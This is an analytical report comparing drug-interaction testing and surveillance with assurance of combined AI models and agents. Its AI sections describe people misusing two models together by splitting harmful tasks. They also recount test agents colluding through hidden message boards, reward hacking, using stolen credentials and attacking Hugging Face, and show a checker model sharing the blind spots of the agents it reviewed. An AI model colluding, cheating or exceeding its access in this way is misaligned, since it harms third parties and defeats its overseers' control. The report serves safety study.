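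In the simplest case, an inhibitor divides the rate at which the enzyme clears a drug by 1 + *C*/*K*. The enzyme slows by about 2 percent when *C*/*K* is at the cutoff of 0.02, and works at half speed when *C*/*K* is 1. The strict cutoff leaves a sensible margin for error, because some drugs reach higher concentrations in the liver than in the blood.

For drugs taken by mouth, ICH adds a separate check on CYP3A enzymes in the gut, where drug concentrations can be much higher. Companies also test whether a drug makes the body produce more of an enzyme, which can leave another medicine too weak to work, as when the antibiotic rifampicin makes contraceptive pills fail. Similar tests cover transporters, the proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells.

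With these tests, researchers can study each drug once instead of testing every pair. If 200 drugs depend on one enzyme and 50 others block it, they form 10,000 pairs but need only 250 studies. A single clinical study can sometimes cover several enzymes. If it finds that a drug has no effect on the enzyme it inhibited most strongly in the laboratory, ICH lets the company rule out an effect on enzymes in the same organ that the drug inhibited less strongly. This shortcut doesn't apply to drugs whose inhibition builds up over time.

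### What the mechanism leaves out

A study with an index drug can represent many drug pairs only if the pairs interact in the same way. M12 covers drugs that change each other's concentration through enzymes or transporters. It omits drugs whose effects combine directly, such as an opioid and a sedative, and some ways one drug can alter another's absorption, including by changing stomach acidity. The European Medicines Agency's *Implementation strategy of ICH Guideline M12 on drug interaction studies* (2024) refers readers to passages in the agency's older guideline for several topics that M12 omits, including herbal products.

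A drug may be unsafe to use even when the mechanism behind its interactions is well understood. One enzyme test can reveal dozens of dangerous combinations, but doctors and pharmacists then have to keep patients from taking them. The Swiss company Roche began selling mibefradil, a drug for high blood pressure and chest pain, in the United States in 1997. Mibefradil strongly inhibited the enzyme CYP3A4, and the list of drugs that patients should not combine with it grew to more than 25. Doctors would have had to check every patient's medicines against this list, and other blood pressure drugs did not have this problem. Roche withdrew mibefradil in 1998, after about a year on the market.

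### Learning from reports

After approval, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or company describes a harmful reaction they suspect a drug caused. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden manages VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global collection of these reports. It contains more than 35 million reports, according to *Peripheral Neuropathy Associated With Proteasome Inhibitors and Immunomodulatory Drugs*.

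*Drug–drug interactions* (Alahmari, Fatani and Ahmed, 2025) counts 167,065 reports of interactions that the US FDA had received before April 2024. The patient died in 14,723 of them. These figures can't show how dangerous interactions are, because the reports describe suspected interactions and nobody knows how many people took the same drugs without harm.

Investigators can still check whether a reaction is unusually common among the reports that mention both drugs. They need to know how common the reaction would be in those reports if the drugs did not interact.

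Norén, Sundberg and colleagues (2007), in *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance*, assume that if two drugs don't interact, the extra risk from taking both is the sum of the extra risks from taking each alone. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a reaction without either drug, 3 percent with only the first and 5 percent with only the second. The first drug adds 2 percentage points and the second adds 4, so 7 percent of patients on both should have the reaction. If 10 percent do, the drugs seem to interact.

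Earlier methods mostly assumed that risks multiply. If the first drug triples a 1 percent risk and the second makes it five times as high, 15 percent of patients on both should have the reaction, so the same observed rate of 10 percent looks reassuringly low. Norén and colleagues prefer to add the risks because this shows how many extra people the combination harms, which matters more to patients and public health.

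### How Omega works

The Omega measure compares the number of reports observed with the number expected:

Ω = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

Suppose a database has 60 reports that mention both drugs. The reaction appears in 1 percent of reports with neither drug and in 3 percent of reports with either one alone, so about 5 percent of the 60, or 3 reports, would be expected to mention it. If 12 do, Omega is log₂(12.5/3.5), or about 1.84. Each unit of Omega means a doubling, so this is about 3.6 times the expected number, after adding 0.5 to both counts.

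Adding 0.5 to the observed and expected numbers of reports prevents false alarms from very small counts. If investigators expect 0.01 reports and receive one, that is a hundred times the expected number. The measure would be 6.6 without the adjustment, but is about 1.6 with it.

Investigators also need to allow for chance. Norén and colleagues calculate a 95 percent interval around Omega and flag a combination only if the lower limit is above zero. For 12 reports against 3 expected, the lower limit is about 0.9, so the combination is flagged. For 3 reports against 0.75 expected, the ratio is the same but the lower limit is about −0.6, so the combination is not flagged. A simpler approximation in *Subset Analysis for Screening Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Using Pharmacovigilance Database* gives a lower limit of about 1.0 for the first case, which leads to the same decision.

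Terfenadine and ketoconazole would easily have met the threshold for a signal. The global database held only 27 reports that mentioned both drugs, but five of them described ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that quickly kills without treatment. The expected number was about 0.26. Omega was 2.86, with a lower limit of 1.33.

The choice between adding and multiplying risks mattered for cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, and gemfibrozil, which also lowers blood fats. Of the 1,431 reports that mentioned both, 1,084 (76 percent) described rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle, compared with an expected 27 percent. Omega flagged the pair, but a standard method that multiplies risks predicted more cases than were reported, because cerivastatin was already quite risky alone.

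### What happens to a signal

A flagged combination is called a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. When Norén and colleagues screened the whole database, they got 14,927 signals, and some of the strongest were misleading. A cluster of about 600 similar reports on cerivastatin and gemfibrozil came from a single law firm. Another strong signal linked the painkiller celecoxib and the antidepressant citalopram to "drug abuse", but the patients had been given one drug instead of the other because the brand names, Celebrex and Celexa, are similar. These mix-ups were a real hazard, but they had nothing to do with how the drugs act in the body.

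Hult and colleagues examined how many signals remain after closer study. They ranked combinations using Omega, possible enzyme conflicts and signs that the person reporting suspected an interaction. They filtered out many known interactions automatically, and a team of 21 specialists then assessed 407 drug pairs. Of these, 157 were already known and ten merited detailed study. Three pairs, or 0.7 percent of those assessed, became published signals.

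One concerned rosuvastatin, another cholesterol drug, and ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots. There were only five good reports of muscle breakdown, but in three of them the patient had taken rosuvastatin for months or years without trouble before starting ticagrelor. That sequence is more convincing than a high count would be, because rosuvastatin can cause muscle breakdown on its own.

The yield of 0.7 percent understates how well the method works. The 157 known interactions were not false alarms, and finding them suggests that the method can detect real ones. But known interactions are easier to find, because doctors are more likely to suspect and report an interaction they have read about. The three published signals are still hypotheses, and Hult and colleagues did not measure how many interactions their method missed.

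Reports that mention a risky drug pair often describe an unrelated harm. *Analysis of drug-drug interactions in spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports from EudraVigilance* examined European reports in which patients took psychiatric drugs with other medicines. Certain antidepressants can increase bleeding in people who take anticoagulants, but only 14 of 42 reports on such pairs involved bleeding. Low blood sodium, the expected harm from combining antidepressants with diuretics, appeared in 22 of 289 reports. Counting every report on a risky pair therefore greatly overestimates the harm from the interaction.

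### Paroxetine and pravastatin

Tatonetti, Denny and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting Drug Interactions From Adverse-Event Reports*, went further than most by checking a signal against other evidence. They were looking for pairs of drugs that together raise blood glucose. Doctors may not recognize or report this effect, so the researchers searched for the pattern of side effects typical of drugs known to disturb glucose. In the FDA's reports, the pattern appeared strongly for people who took both the antidepressant paroxetine and the cholesterol drug pravastatin.

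The researchers then used health records from three medical centers to compare glucose in 239 patients, 104 of them with diabetes, before and after they started taking both drugs. Glucose rose by an average of 19 milligrams per deciliter overall, and by 48 in patients with diabetes. For comparison, a healthy fasting level is below 100, and doctors diagnose diabetes at 126. The researchers found no similar rise in patients who took only one of the drugs or other combinations of a statin and a similar antidepressant.

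Finally, they gave the drugs to mice made insulin-resistant by a high-fat diet, and glucose rose in the mice that received both. Fierce Biotech's *FDA data analysis reveals adverse drug combo* reported that up to a million Americans might be taking the combination.

A later study did not reproduce the effect. Researchers at the Palo Alto Medical Foundation compared 65 observations from patients on paroxetine and pravastatin with 2,084 from patients on 19 other pairs of a statin and a similar antidepressant. After adjusting for diabetes, weight and other differences, they found no significant difference in three measures of blood glucose.

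Their sample was small but probably large enough to show an average difference of 19. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 40, the average of 65 readings has a 95 percent margin of error of about 10. But the sample mixed patients with and without diabetes, so a large effect confined to one group would be harder to see. The designs also differed, since the 2011 study followed the same patients over time and the Palo Alto study compared different patients.

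*Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose* found no sign in FDA reports from 2004 to 2024 that pravastatin raises glucose. That fits the 2011 finding about pravastatin alone but doesn't test the pair, so the interaction is still unconfirmed. The 2011 study's evidence was unusually varied for a signal found in a database, but the failure to reproduce the interaction in patients is a good reason for caution.

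### Where surveillance falls short

People report only some of the harm they see. This doesn't bias Omega if they underreport every drug and reaction to the same extent, or if they report some drugs more than others, because Omega compares shares of reports. But suppose publicity makes doctors twice as likely to report one reaction when a patient takes a particular pair of drugs. Thirty expected reports would become sixty, and Omega would flag an interaction that doesn't exist.

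Illness can also produce a false signal, because patients who take two drugs are often sicker than those who take one. For example, *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* studied two drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that itself makes infections more likely. By one measure, pneumonia appeared in reports on the combination 1.5 times as often as expected. When the researchers used a comparison group whose cancer had returned, the ratio fell slightly to 1.43, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.07, so it was no longer clearly above 1.

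Combinations of three or more drugs are much harder to study than pairs, and Negishi, Oshima and colleagues (2022) write that little is known about them in *Possibility of Multiple Drug-Drug Interactions in Patients Treated with Statins*. Suppose each of three drugs appears in 1 percent of the reports in a database of 35 million, independently of the others. Any two will appear together in about 3,500 reports, but all three in only about 35. If one report in a thousand normally mentions a given reaction, investigators would expect 3.5 cases among the reports with a particular pair and 0.035 among those with all three drugs. Most drugs appear in far fewer than 1 percent of reports. Even some pairs are difficult to study with one country's data. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* reports that a single country would have too few informative reports on the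 cancer drug gemcitabine taken with an oral anticoagulant.

Knowing about an interaction doesn't stop people from combining the drugs. Cerivastatin came with instructions from the start not to prescribe it with gemfibrozil, yet the global database received more than a thousand reports of muscle breakdown in patients who took both. Prescribing software can warn doctors about a dangerous pair, but they dismiss many of its alerts, partly because so many are about minor risks. If a safety agency added every weak signal to the software, doctors could become more likely to miss the serious warnings.

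The most basic weakness of surveillance is that it starts with people who have already been harmed. If doctors report one case in twenty, 12 reports represent about 240 injured patients. Laboratory enzyme tests can prevent some of these injuries, so surveillance works best as a backup for interactions that nobody could predict.

### What surveillance needs

Products have to be identifiable. A common dictionary of more than 150,000 medicines and vaccines lets analysts combine reports from many countries. A drug's composition also has to stay the same long enough for reports to accumulate. If it changed every month under the same name, analysts could learn little about the current version from old reports.

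Exposure records have to show what each patient took and when. Hult and colleagues found that assessing an interaction requires more detail about timing than assessing a single drug, since the best clue may be that the harm began when the patient added a second drug. Many reports lack this information, which *Drug-Drug Interactions Leading to Adverse Drug Reactions with Rivaroxaban* attributes to VigiBase accepting reports with empty fields. Estimating the risk also requires records of people who took the drugs without harm, which a collection of reports doesn't include.

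Someone has to recognize the outcome as harm and suspect the drugs. This is fairly likely for a rare and dramatic event such as muscle breakdown, and much less likely for a small rise in glucose. They also need an organization to report the harm to. That organization needs enough reports to see a pattern and specialists to investigate it. Regulators need the power to require warnings or remove a drug from sale.

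Even if all this works, the interaction will harm some patients before anyone detects it. Regulators can accept that more easily when each case harms one patient and they can stop further use than when a single event could harm thousands at once.

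## Hazards observed in combinations of AI models and tools

People combine AI models that different makers tested separately, much as patients combine medicines. When a combination causes harm, it matters whether one part could have caused it alone, because better tests of that part might then have been enough to prevent it.

### Misuse of two models together

AI companies train their most capable models to refuse harmful requests. Weaker models that anyone can download often refuse less, but they may not be capable enough to do much damage. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether someone could use both kinds together to cause harm that they couldn't cause with either alone.

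For some tasks, a person decided in advance which model would do which part. For others, the weaker model divided the work. In both cases, the stronger model received only requests that were harmless in themselves, so nobody had to get around its safety training.

The researchers also gave whole tasks to single models, and in another test split a task but used the same model for every part. That test shows whether any gain comes from splitting the work or from mixing models.

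One task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. The strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, never succeeded by itself in 300 attempts. These are the success rates for three of the weaker models:

| Weaker model | Best result alone | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

With Llama, nearly all of the harm needed the combination. Dividing the work without a second model hardly helped Llama, which reached only 3 percent that way. Mistral alone achieved about half of the combined rate, and Mixtral alone about four-fifths. Mixtral's gain of 6 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.7, so it could be due to chance. The paper's title calls the models "safe", which is generous to Mistral and Mixtral, since they produced flawed code in about a quarter of attempts without help.

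The other tasks gave similar results. For three sets of explicit images, the combination succeeded 14, 30 and 54 percent of the time, compared with 4, 2 and 12 percent for the best single model. For hacking scripts, the best combination reached 22 percent and the best single model 11 percent. The combination also did better at writing tweets meant to turn particular people against a politician, especially when the same tweets had to sway two people.

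The evidence is weaker for some tasks than for others. GPT-4 graded the code and scripts and simulated the people who read the tweets. The researchers labeled the images themselves, without knowing how each had been made. Grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3 to 43 percent, but they could matter for the smaller differences. Jones and colleagues also made only limited attempts to trick the stronger models, and they suspect that a single model would have been enough for some tasks with a better trick.

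These combinations would fail if every available model refused the harmful share of the work, so one could blame the weaker model for agreeing to do it. But the company that makes the stronger model does not control the weaker one. The company's own tests would show a success rate of zero for Claude 3 Opus, even though that model raised Llama's rate by 40 points.

Jones and colleagues published the work at a conference in 2025, but the models they used are now more than two years old. The researchers expected the problem to grow, because success rates generally rose as either model improved. Mixtral's results suggest, however, that once a freely available model can do a harmful task alone, combining models should contribute less to that task and more to harder ones.

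### How groups of agents fail at ordinary work

Most failures involve no adversary. Developers often connect several AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through a task over many steps. One agent might write code and another review it.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied how such groups fail. As *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes their work, they developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of agents at work, with the help of expert annotators. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full collection has more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. The failures fall into three groups:

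- system design, as when an agent ignores its task or its assigned role
- misalignment between agents, as when one agent ignores what another has told it
- verification, as when no agent checks the result properly

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) connects these groups with three places where developers can add checks: the instructions to each agent, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

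Some of these failures, such as ignoring instructions or skipping a check, can happen with a single agent, but several others can happen only when agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) makes this point about an experiment in which an agent could consult a stronger model. When something other than the agent decided when to consult, ignoring the advice became a common new kind of failure on a test of software repair. However, the researchers classified only failed runs. An agent that ignored good advice might have failed without an advisor too, so the count doesn't show how many failures the connection to the advisor caused.

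To find that out, researchers have to give the same tasks to a single agent. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an early version of the study by Cemri and his colleagues started from the observation that groups of agents often do worse than single agents. Clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve the problem. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and his colleagues also argued that better models would not remove all of these failures, because even skilled individuals fail in a badly designed organization. This is plausible, but experiments with the models of 2025 can't confirm a prediction about future models.

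*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure that clearly depended on combining agents. Several agents were estimating a probability, and a minority had the right view until criticism from the others suppressed it. An agent from that minority would have done better alone. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

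### Whether one agent is to blame

Researchers often try to trace a failure to one agent. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts had to name the single agent mainly responsible for each failure and the step where that agent went wrong. They discussed doubtful cases until they agreed. This method produces tidy data, but it relies on the assumption that one agent was mainly responsible for each failure.

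*Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports that three annotators, before any discussion, all picked the same point of failure in 74 percent of cases, and at least two of them agreed in 96 percent. Most failures therefore have a recognizable starting point. In the remaining quarter, the blame may be shared, or the records may be hard to read.

Developers may not notice a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that groups of agents often finish a task wrongly without producing an error message. It also reports that different models fail in characteristic ways, and that the arrangement of the agents affects what happens to a partly wrong result. A developer who replaces one model with another may therefore get different failures from the same design.

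### Hazards without a faulty agent

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, looked at groups of agents that one company controls completely. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list six ways such a group can fail:

- One agent's mistake spreads to the others.
- Agents misunderstand each other.
- Agents built on similar models make the same mistake.
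- Agents agree with each other too readily.
- An agent misjudges what another knows or will do.
- Agents pursue goals that conflict.

Their examples are hypothetical, but they help to separate faults in the parts from faults in the combination:

| Example | Did an agent make an error? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A forecasting agent reads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000 | Yes | Other agents order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks |
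| An engineering agent reports that a damaged substation is "stable" | No | A publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes another blackout |
| A sales agent predicts high demand for a product | No | One agent orders a large stock while another raises the price so far that nobody buys it |

In the forecasting example, a better test of one agent could have prevented the loss, although the other agents made it much larger. The substation example is an interoperability hazard in Redmond's sense, because engineers and the public understand "stable" differently. It closely resembles the order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready". In the pricing example, both agents respond sensibly to the same forecast, and the loss occurs because they do so at the same time.

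Such examples show that these hazards are possible, but not how often they occur. They also cover only the case where one company can set the rules for every agent, which is the easiest case for an integrator.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit known software weaknesses. It had launched tens of thousands of agents with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other.

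The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR's investigators, working with one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service meant to supply software. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack.

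The service had become one of the hidden channels that Kopetz and colleagues warn about. It would have been harmless if ordinary programs had been using it, because they don't look for ways to leave each other messages.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

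Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the expected answers, but their recorded reasoning shows that they thought an automatic scorer would read their logs and reject any answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. In STPA's terms, the agents acted on a faulty process model.

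OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents in training left each other notes in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the service, erased the messages and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents had a new message board running the next day. Incident responders did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. As with Mars Polar Lander, different people had seen parts of the problem beforehand.

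### What the group could do that one agent could not

Agents shared discoveries, so each could start from what the others had learned. One agent whose budget was running out passed its notes to another that had the same task and more time. The recipient then assigned work to many others and became one of the main organizers.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the group useful information. A lone agent could not do this, because it could not use the result afterwards. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

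This judgment is uncertain because METR did not run the comparison, and it notes that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal. By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

Running more agents also makes rare behavior more likely to appear. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A tester who runs one agent 100 times has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it happen. If a company launches 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 86 percent. After that, the agents' tendency to join matters more than their tendency to start. Here, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began took part in it.

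The agents' tendency to start a message board was probably stronger than this example shows. Other agents had set up a separate board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that created the main board did not know about it. METR adds that improvised message boards have also been reported in incidents with other companies' agents.

### A fault of the combination or of the model

OpenAI describes the incident as a rare coincidence of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. On this reading, the combination caused the incident. Persistence is useful when a task is hard but possible, an impossible task does little harm if the agent gives up, and OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an approved tool.

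The best evidence for this reading comes from changing the model's surroundings. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later measured how often a model would break into other systems during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and instructions that customers normally get. This suggests that a model's behavior in one setting may be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

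The other reading is that the fault was in the model and the combination exposed it. OpenAI's review of past training also supports this reading. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over the training runs that produced the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases increased sharply. In one training task, an agent copied a hidden reference answer and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely.

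Single agents had also overstepped without encouragement from others. In early May, before agents began leaving each other notes, one agent with an impossible task tried to break through the limits on its internet access. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behavior matches its developers' intentions) as of security.

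OpenAI has a stake in both parts of this account, because calling the incident a rare coincidence makes a repeat seem less likely and the finding about normal instructions reassures customers. The evidence that its own training rewarded cheating is more convincing because it embarrasses the company.

By Leveson's standard, this was not a component interaction accident, because the agents violated their specification. They were instructed to use only the intended method, and METR found that agents recognized the attack as outside their task. But the hazard was still emergent, because without the shared channel a disobedient agent could have used only its own discoveries.

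The two readings are also hard to separate because the model's behavior came partly from an earlier combination of model, tasks and scoring system. Some training tasks were broken, and the scoring system rewarded the model for finding ways around them. Fixing those tasks alone would have changed the model's behavior.

An experiment could separate the causes by running the same model in eight conditions, which combine possible or impossible tasks, a shared channel or none, and short or long time limits. OpenAI has partly answered the question by reporting that agents were more likely to use the message board when their tasks were harder and they had worked for longer. But it shut down the main model after the incident, and METR could not run it. METR's investigation also did not cover the causes in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*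 reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs encouraged such behavior.

On present evidence, the attack probably needed both the model's training, which made agents willing to cheat and to help each other do it, and the shared channel, which allowed one agent's discovery to become an attack by hundreds. A thorough test of a single agent might have revealed the willingness to cheat, but it could not have shown how quickly the others would join.

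### Using one model to check another

Developers often use a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. How well this works depends on whether the two models make the same errors. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that both models are blind to, and *m* the chance that the checker misses any other error. The share of outputs that are wrong and still pass is

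*e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

Suppose one model is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a second model that checks its outputs misses 10 percent of the errors outside their shared blind spots. If the models share no blind spots, 1 percent of outputs are wrong but pass the check. If half of the first model's errors fall in shared blind spots, the figure is 5.5 percent. Adding another checker with the same blind spots lowers it only to about 5 percent because that checker misses the same errors, just as a third identical inertial unit would not have prevented the loss of Ariane 5.

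Reid and colleagues think the risk is greatest when all the agents use the same underlying model, which they say is the usual arrangement. They warn that models from different companies can also share blind spots, because their developers use similar designs, training methods and data. In their hypothetical example, five agents check financial transactions for fraud, and all five miss a new scheme because they are versions of one model. The agents' agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable. Reid and colleagues also cite Estornell and Liu (2024), who found that similar models debating a question tend to settle on the answer most of them already gave.

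A checker's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, a checker that approves everything is right 90 percent of the time. For each pair of models, the developer needs to measure how many of the wrong outputs the checker approves.

The Hugging Face investigation gives a real example of a weak check. The records were so long that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The model's reviews often reflected the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description. The first review did not make the deception clear. A second review by the same model suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

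This might be a shared blind spot, or GPT-5.6 Sol might be too lenient toward any agent. About 95 percent of the attacking agents used a different OpenAI model, and METR did not report a comparison with a checker from another company. Using different models does not guarantee a clear answer either. In *MAESTRO*, several models judged the same results and disagreed about why the agents had failed. This suggests their errors were not identical, but someone still had to decide which model was right.

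Reviewing individual actions may work better than summarizing an agent's reasoning. OpenAI offers customers a system in which another model reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary tests on records of the attack, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The result may be better because judging a single action is easier than summarizing millions of words of reasoning. But the agents in those records were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and they had no reason to disguise their actions from a reviewer because none was present.

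## Assurance techniques for a fixed AI pipeline

An AI pipeline is a closed composition when a company assembles it from a fixed list of models, tools and versions and lets nobody else add to it. This is the easiest case for an integrator, who knows every part, can test the parts together and can stop the whole pipeline if something goes wrong. But assurance techniques from older fields depend on conditions that a fixed list of parts does not always meet.

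| Technique | Condition that makes it work | Does a fixed AI pipeline meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning (avionics) | Something outside the parts keeps them separate, and engineers know every path between them | Yes around the tools, but not inside a model, which mixes everything it reads |
| Usage domains (avionics) | The maker can list every limit that matters, and the integrator checks the planned use against the list | Yes for ordinary software, only partly for a model that accepts any text |
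| Incremental acceptance (avionics) | Parts stay unchanged, and a new part does not undermine the evidence about the others | Yes for ordinary software, but a new model needs new tests of the whole |
| Shared-interface approval (diabetes devices) | The interface covers everything that matters, with limits that testers can measure | Yes for data formats and permissions, not for the meaning of text |
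| Mission-level tests (defense) | Testers know the missions, can measure success and can reproduce realistic conditions | Mostly, but the results are rates that hold only for similar inputs |
| Mechanism screening (drugs) | Many harmful combinations share a few known mechanisms | Probably for data leaks, unknown for the ways models influence each other |
| Surveillance (drugs) | Reports identify the products, records show who used them, and people notice the harm | Yes inside one company that keeps good logs, not yet across companies |

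STPA is not in the table because it mainly requires someone who knows the system well enough to draw its whole control structure, and the integrator of a fixed pipeline should have that knowledge.

In most rows, ordinary software meets the condition and the language model does not. How much this matters depends on what the other parts need the model to guarantee. Engineers can use contracts to work out those guarantees.

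### How contracts fit together

A contract, such as the FDA's accuracy limits for glucose monitors, pairs an assumption (A) with a guarantee (G). Engineers check two connected parts separately:

- Part 1 guarantees G1 if A1 holds.
- Part 2 guarantees G2 if A2 holds.

If data flows only from part 1 to part 2, engineers can trust the pair when part 1's assumption (A1) holds and its guarantee (G1) implies part 2's assumption (A2). If the parts affect each other, part 2's guarantee (G2) must also imply A1, and the reasoning must not be circular. In practice, each part may supply only some of what the other assumes. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) allows for this, and the pair's surroundings must then supply the rest.

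*Pacti* (2023) describes a way to calculate combined contracts and gives a simple numerical example. Part 1 accepts inputs up to 2 and guarantees that its output is no larger than its input. Part 2 accepts inputs only up to 1. Part 1 could output 2, so its guarantee (G1) does not imply part 2's assumption (A2). Engineers can still connect the parts if they limit the pipeline's input to 1, which is stricter than part 1 needs by itself.

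Circular reasoning is easy to miss. Suppose the company assistant reads earlier forum posts before it drafts a new one. The model guarantees that its drafts contain no private data if the posts it reads contain none, and the posting tool guarantees that the forum contains no private data if the drafts contain none. Each guarantee satisfies the other's assumption, but if a customer's address is already on the forum, the model can copy it into the next draft without either part breaking its contract.

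Engineers can avoid a circular argument by reasoning forward in time. They check that the forum contains no private data at the start, then show that a forum without private data leads to a draft without any, and that such a draft adds none to the forum. They also have to rule out other sources of private data, such as customers who post their own details.

### The missing constraint in the assistant

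The original assistant's contracts fail at a simpler point. The database tool assumes that the employee may see the record and guarantees that the record is accurate. The model then guarantees only that it follows instructions and writes clearly. The posting tool assumes that its text is cleared for publication and guarantees to publish exactly that text, but neither of the earlier guarantees implies that the text is cleared.

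*λ_A* (2026) describes a type system for connecting agents and reports that it finds bugs in real agent configurations. But a check that compared only data types would pass the assistant without revealing the gap, because a customer record and a forum post are both text.

The missing constraint, which STPA produced earlier, is that after a session has retrieved a customer record, an employee must approve the exact wording of any post. The integrator can enforce this with a gate in front of the posting tool. The gate guarantees that an employee has approved the text. This satisfies the posting tool's assumption if "cleared" means "approved".

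The gate cannot apply this rule from the posting request alone, because the request does not show whether the session retrieved a record earlier. *Soteria* (2026) sets conditions on each tool's inputs and outputs, and separate rules for the whole sequence of calls.

The approval must also apply to only one text and one destination, or the model could get approval for one draft and post another. *CONTINUITY* (2026) sets a similar condition for untrusted data that enters a protected field. The release must name the value and the field, and the permitted action must match the action the tool carries out.

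However, the gate still depends on employees to notice private data. If they overlook it in 2 percent of the drafts that contain it, those drafts will still reach the forum. An integrator can prove that the gate blocks all unapproved text, but can only measure how often people approve text they should have rejected.

### Techniques that carry over nearly intact

Partitioning works well around a model. The integrator can run the database tool and the posting tool as separate programs, give each only the access it needs, and send every call through software that the model cannot change. If the model malfunctions and requests a forbidden action, these limits prevent it from carrying the action out. The integrator still has to know every path between the parts. Even in a test that OpenAI ran entirely itself, its agents communicated through a service meant only to supply software.

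Partitioning does not work inside a single conversation, because the instructions, the customer's record and the forum posts are all in the same text, and any part of it can affect what the model writes next. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a programming language in which developers can start separate conversations, clear them and label the data they contain. Its main result is a limit on how labeled data can influence outputs. The assistant could write the forum post in a new conversation that has never contained the customer's record. This would prevent the leak, but the post might be too vague to get a useful answer.

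Incremental acceptance, which aircraft makers practice under DO-297, also suits the ordinary software in a pipeline. In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007), one contract dominates another if it assumes less and promises more. A new posting tool whose contract dominates the old one's can replace it without revisiting the assurance argument for the rest of the pipeline. This works only if the contract covers everything that matters, such as how often the tool may connect to a device with a small battery.

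Software can also enforce rules about the order of tool calls. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, turned written procedures into contracts that a program checks before each call. They tried this on customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and health care. Some tasks were allowed under the procedure and others were forbidden:

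| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Agent with the procedure in its instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

The second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as the contracts did, but it also stopped most of the legitimate work. With a weaker agent, written instructions blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98 percent. The contracts' rules don't depend on which model the agent uses, which is an advantage for an integrator.

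The test favored the contracts because the researchers derived them from the same procedures that the benchmark uses to score the agents. The results therefore show that software can enforce a known rule, but they don't show that it can supply a missing one. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, the company whose software they started from.

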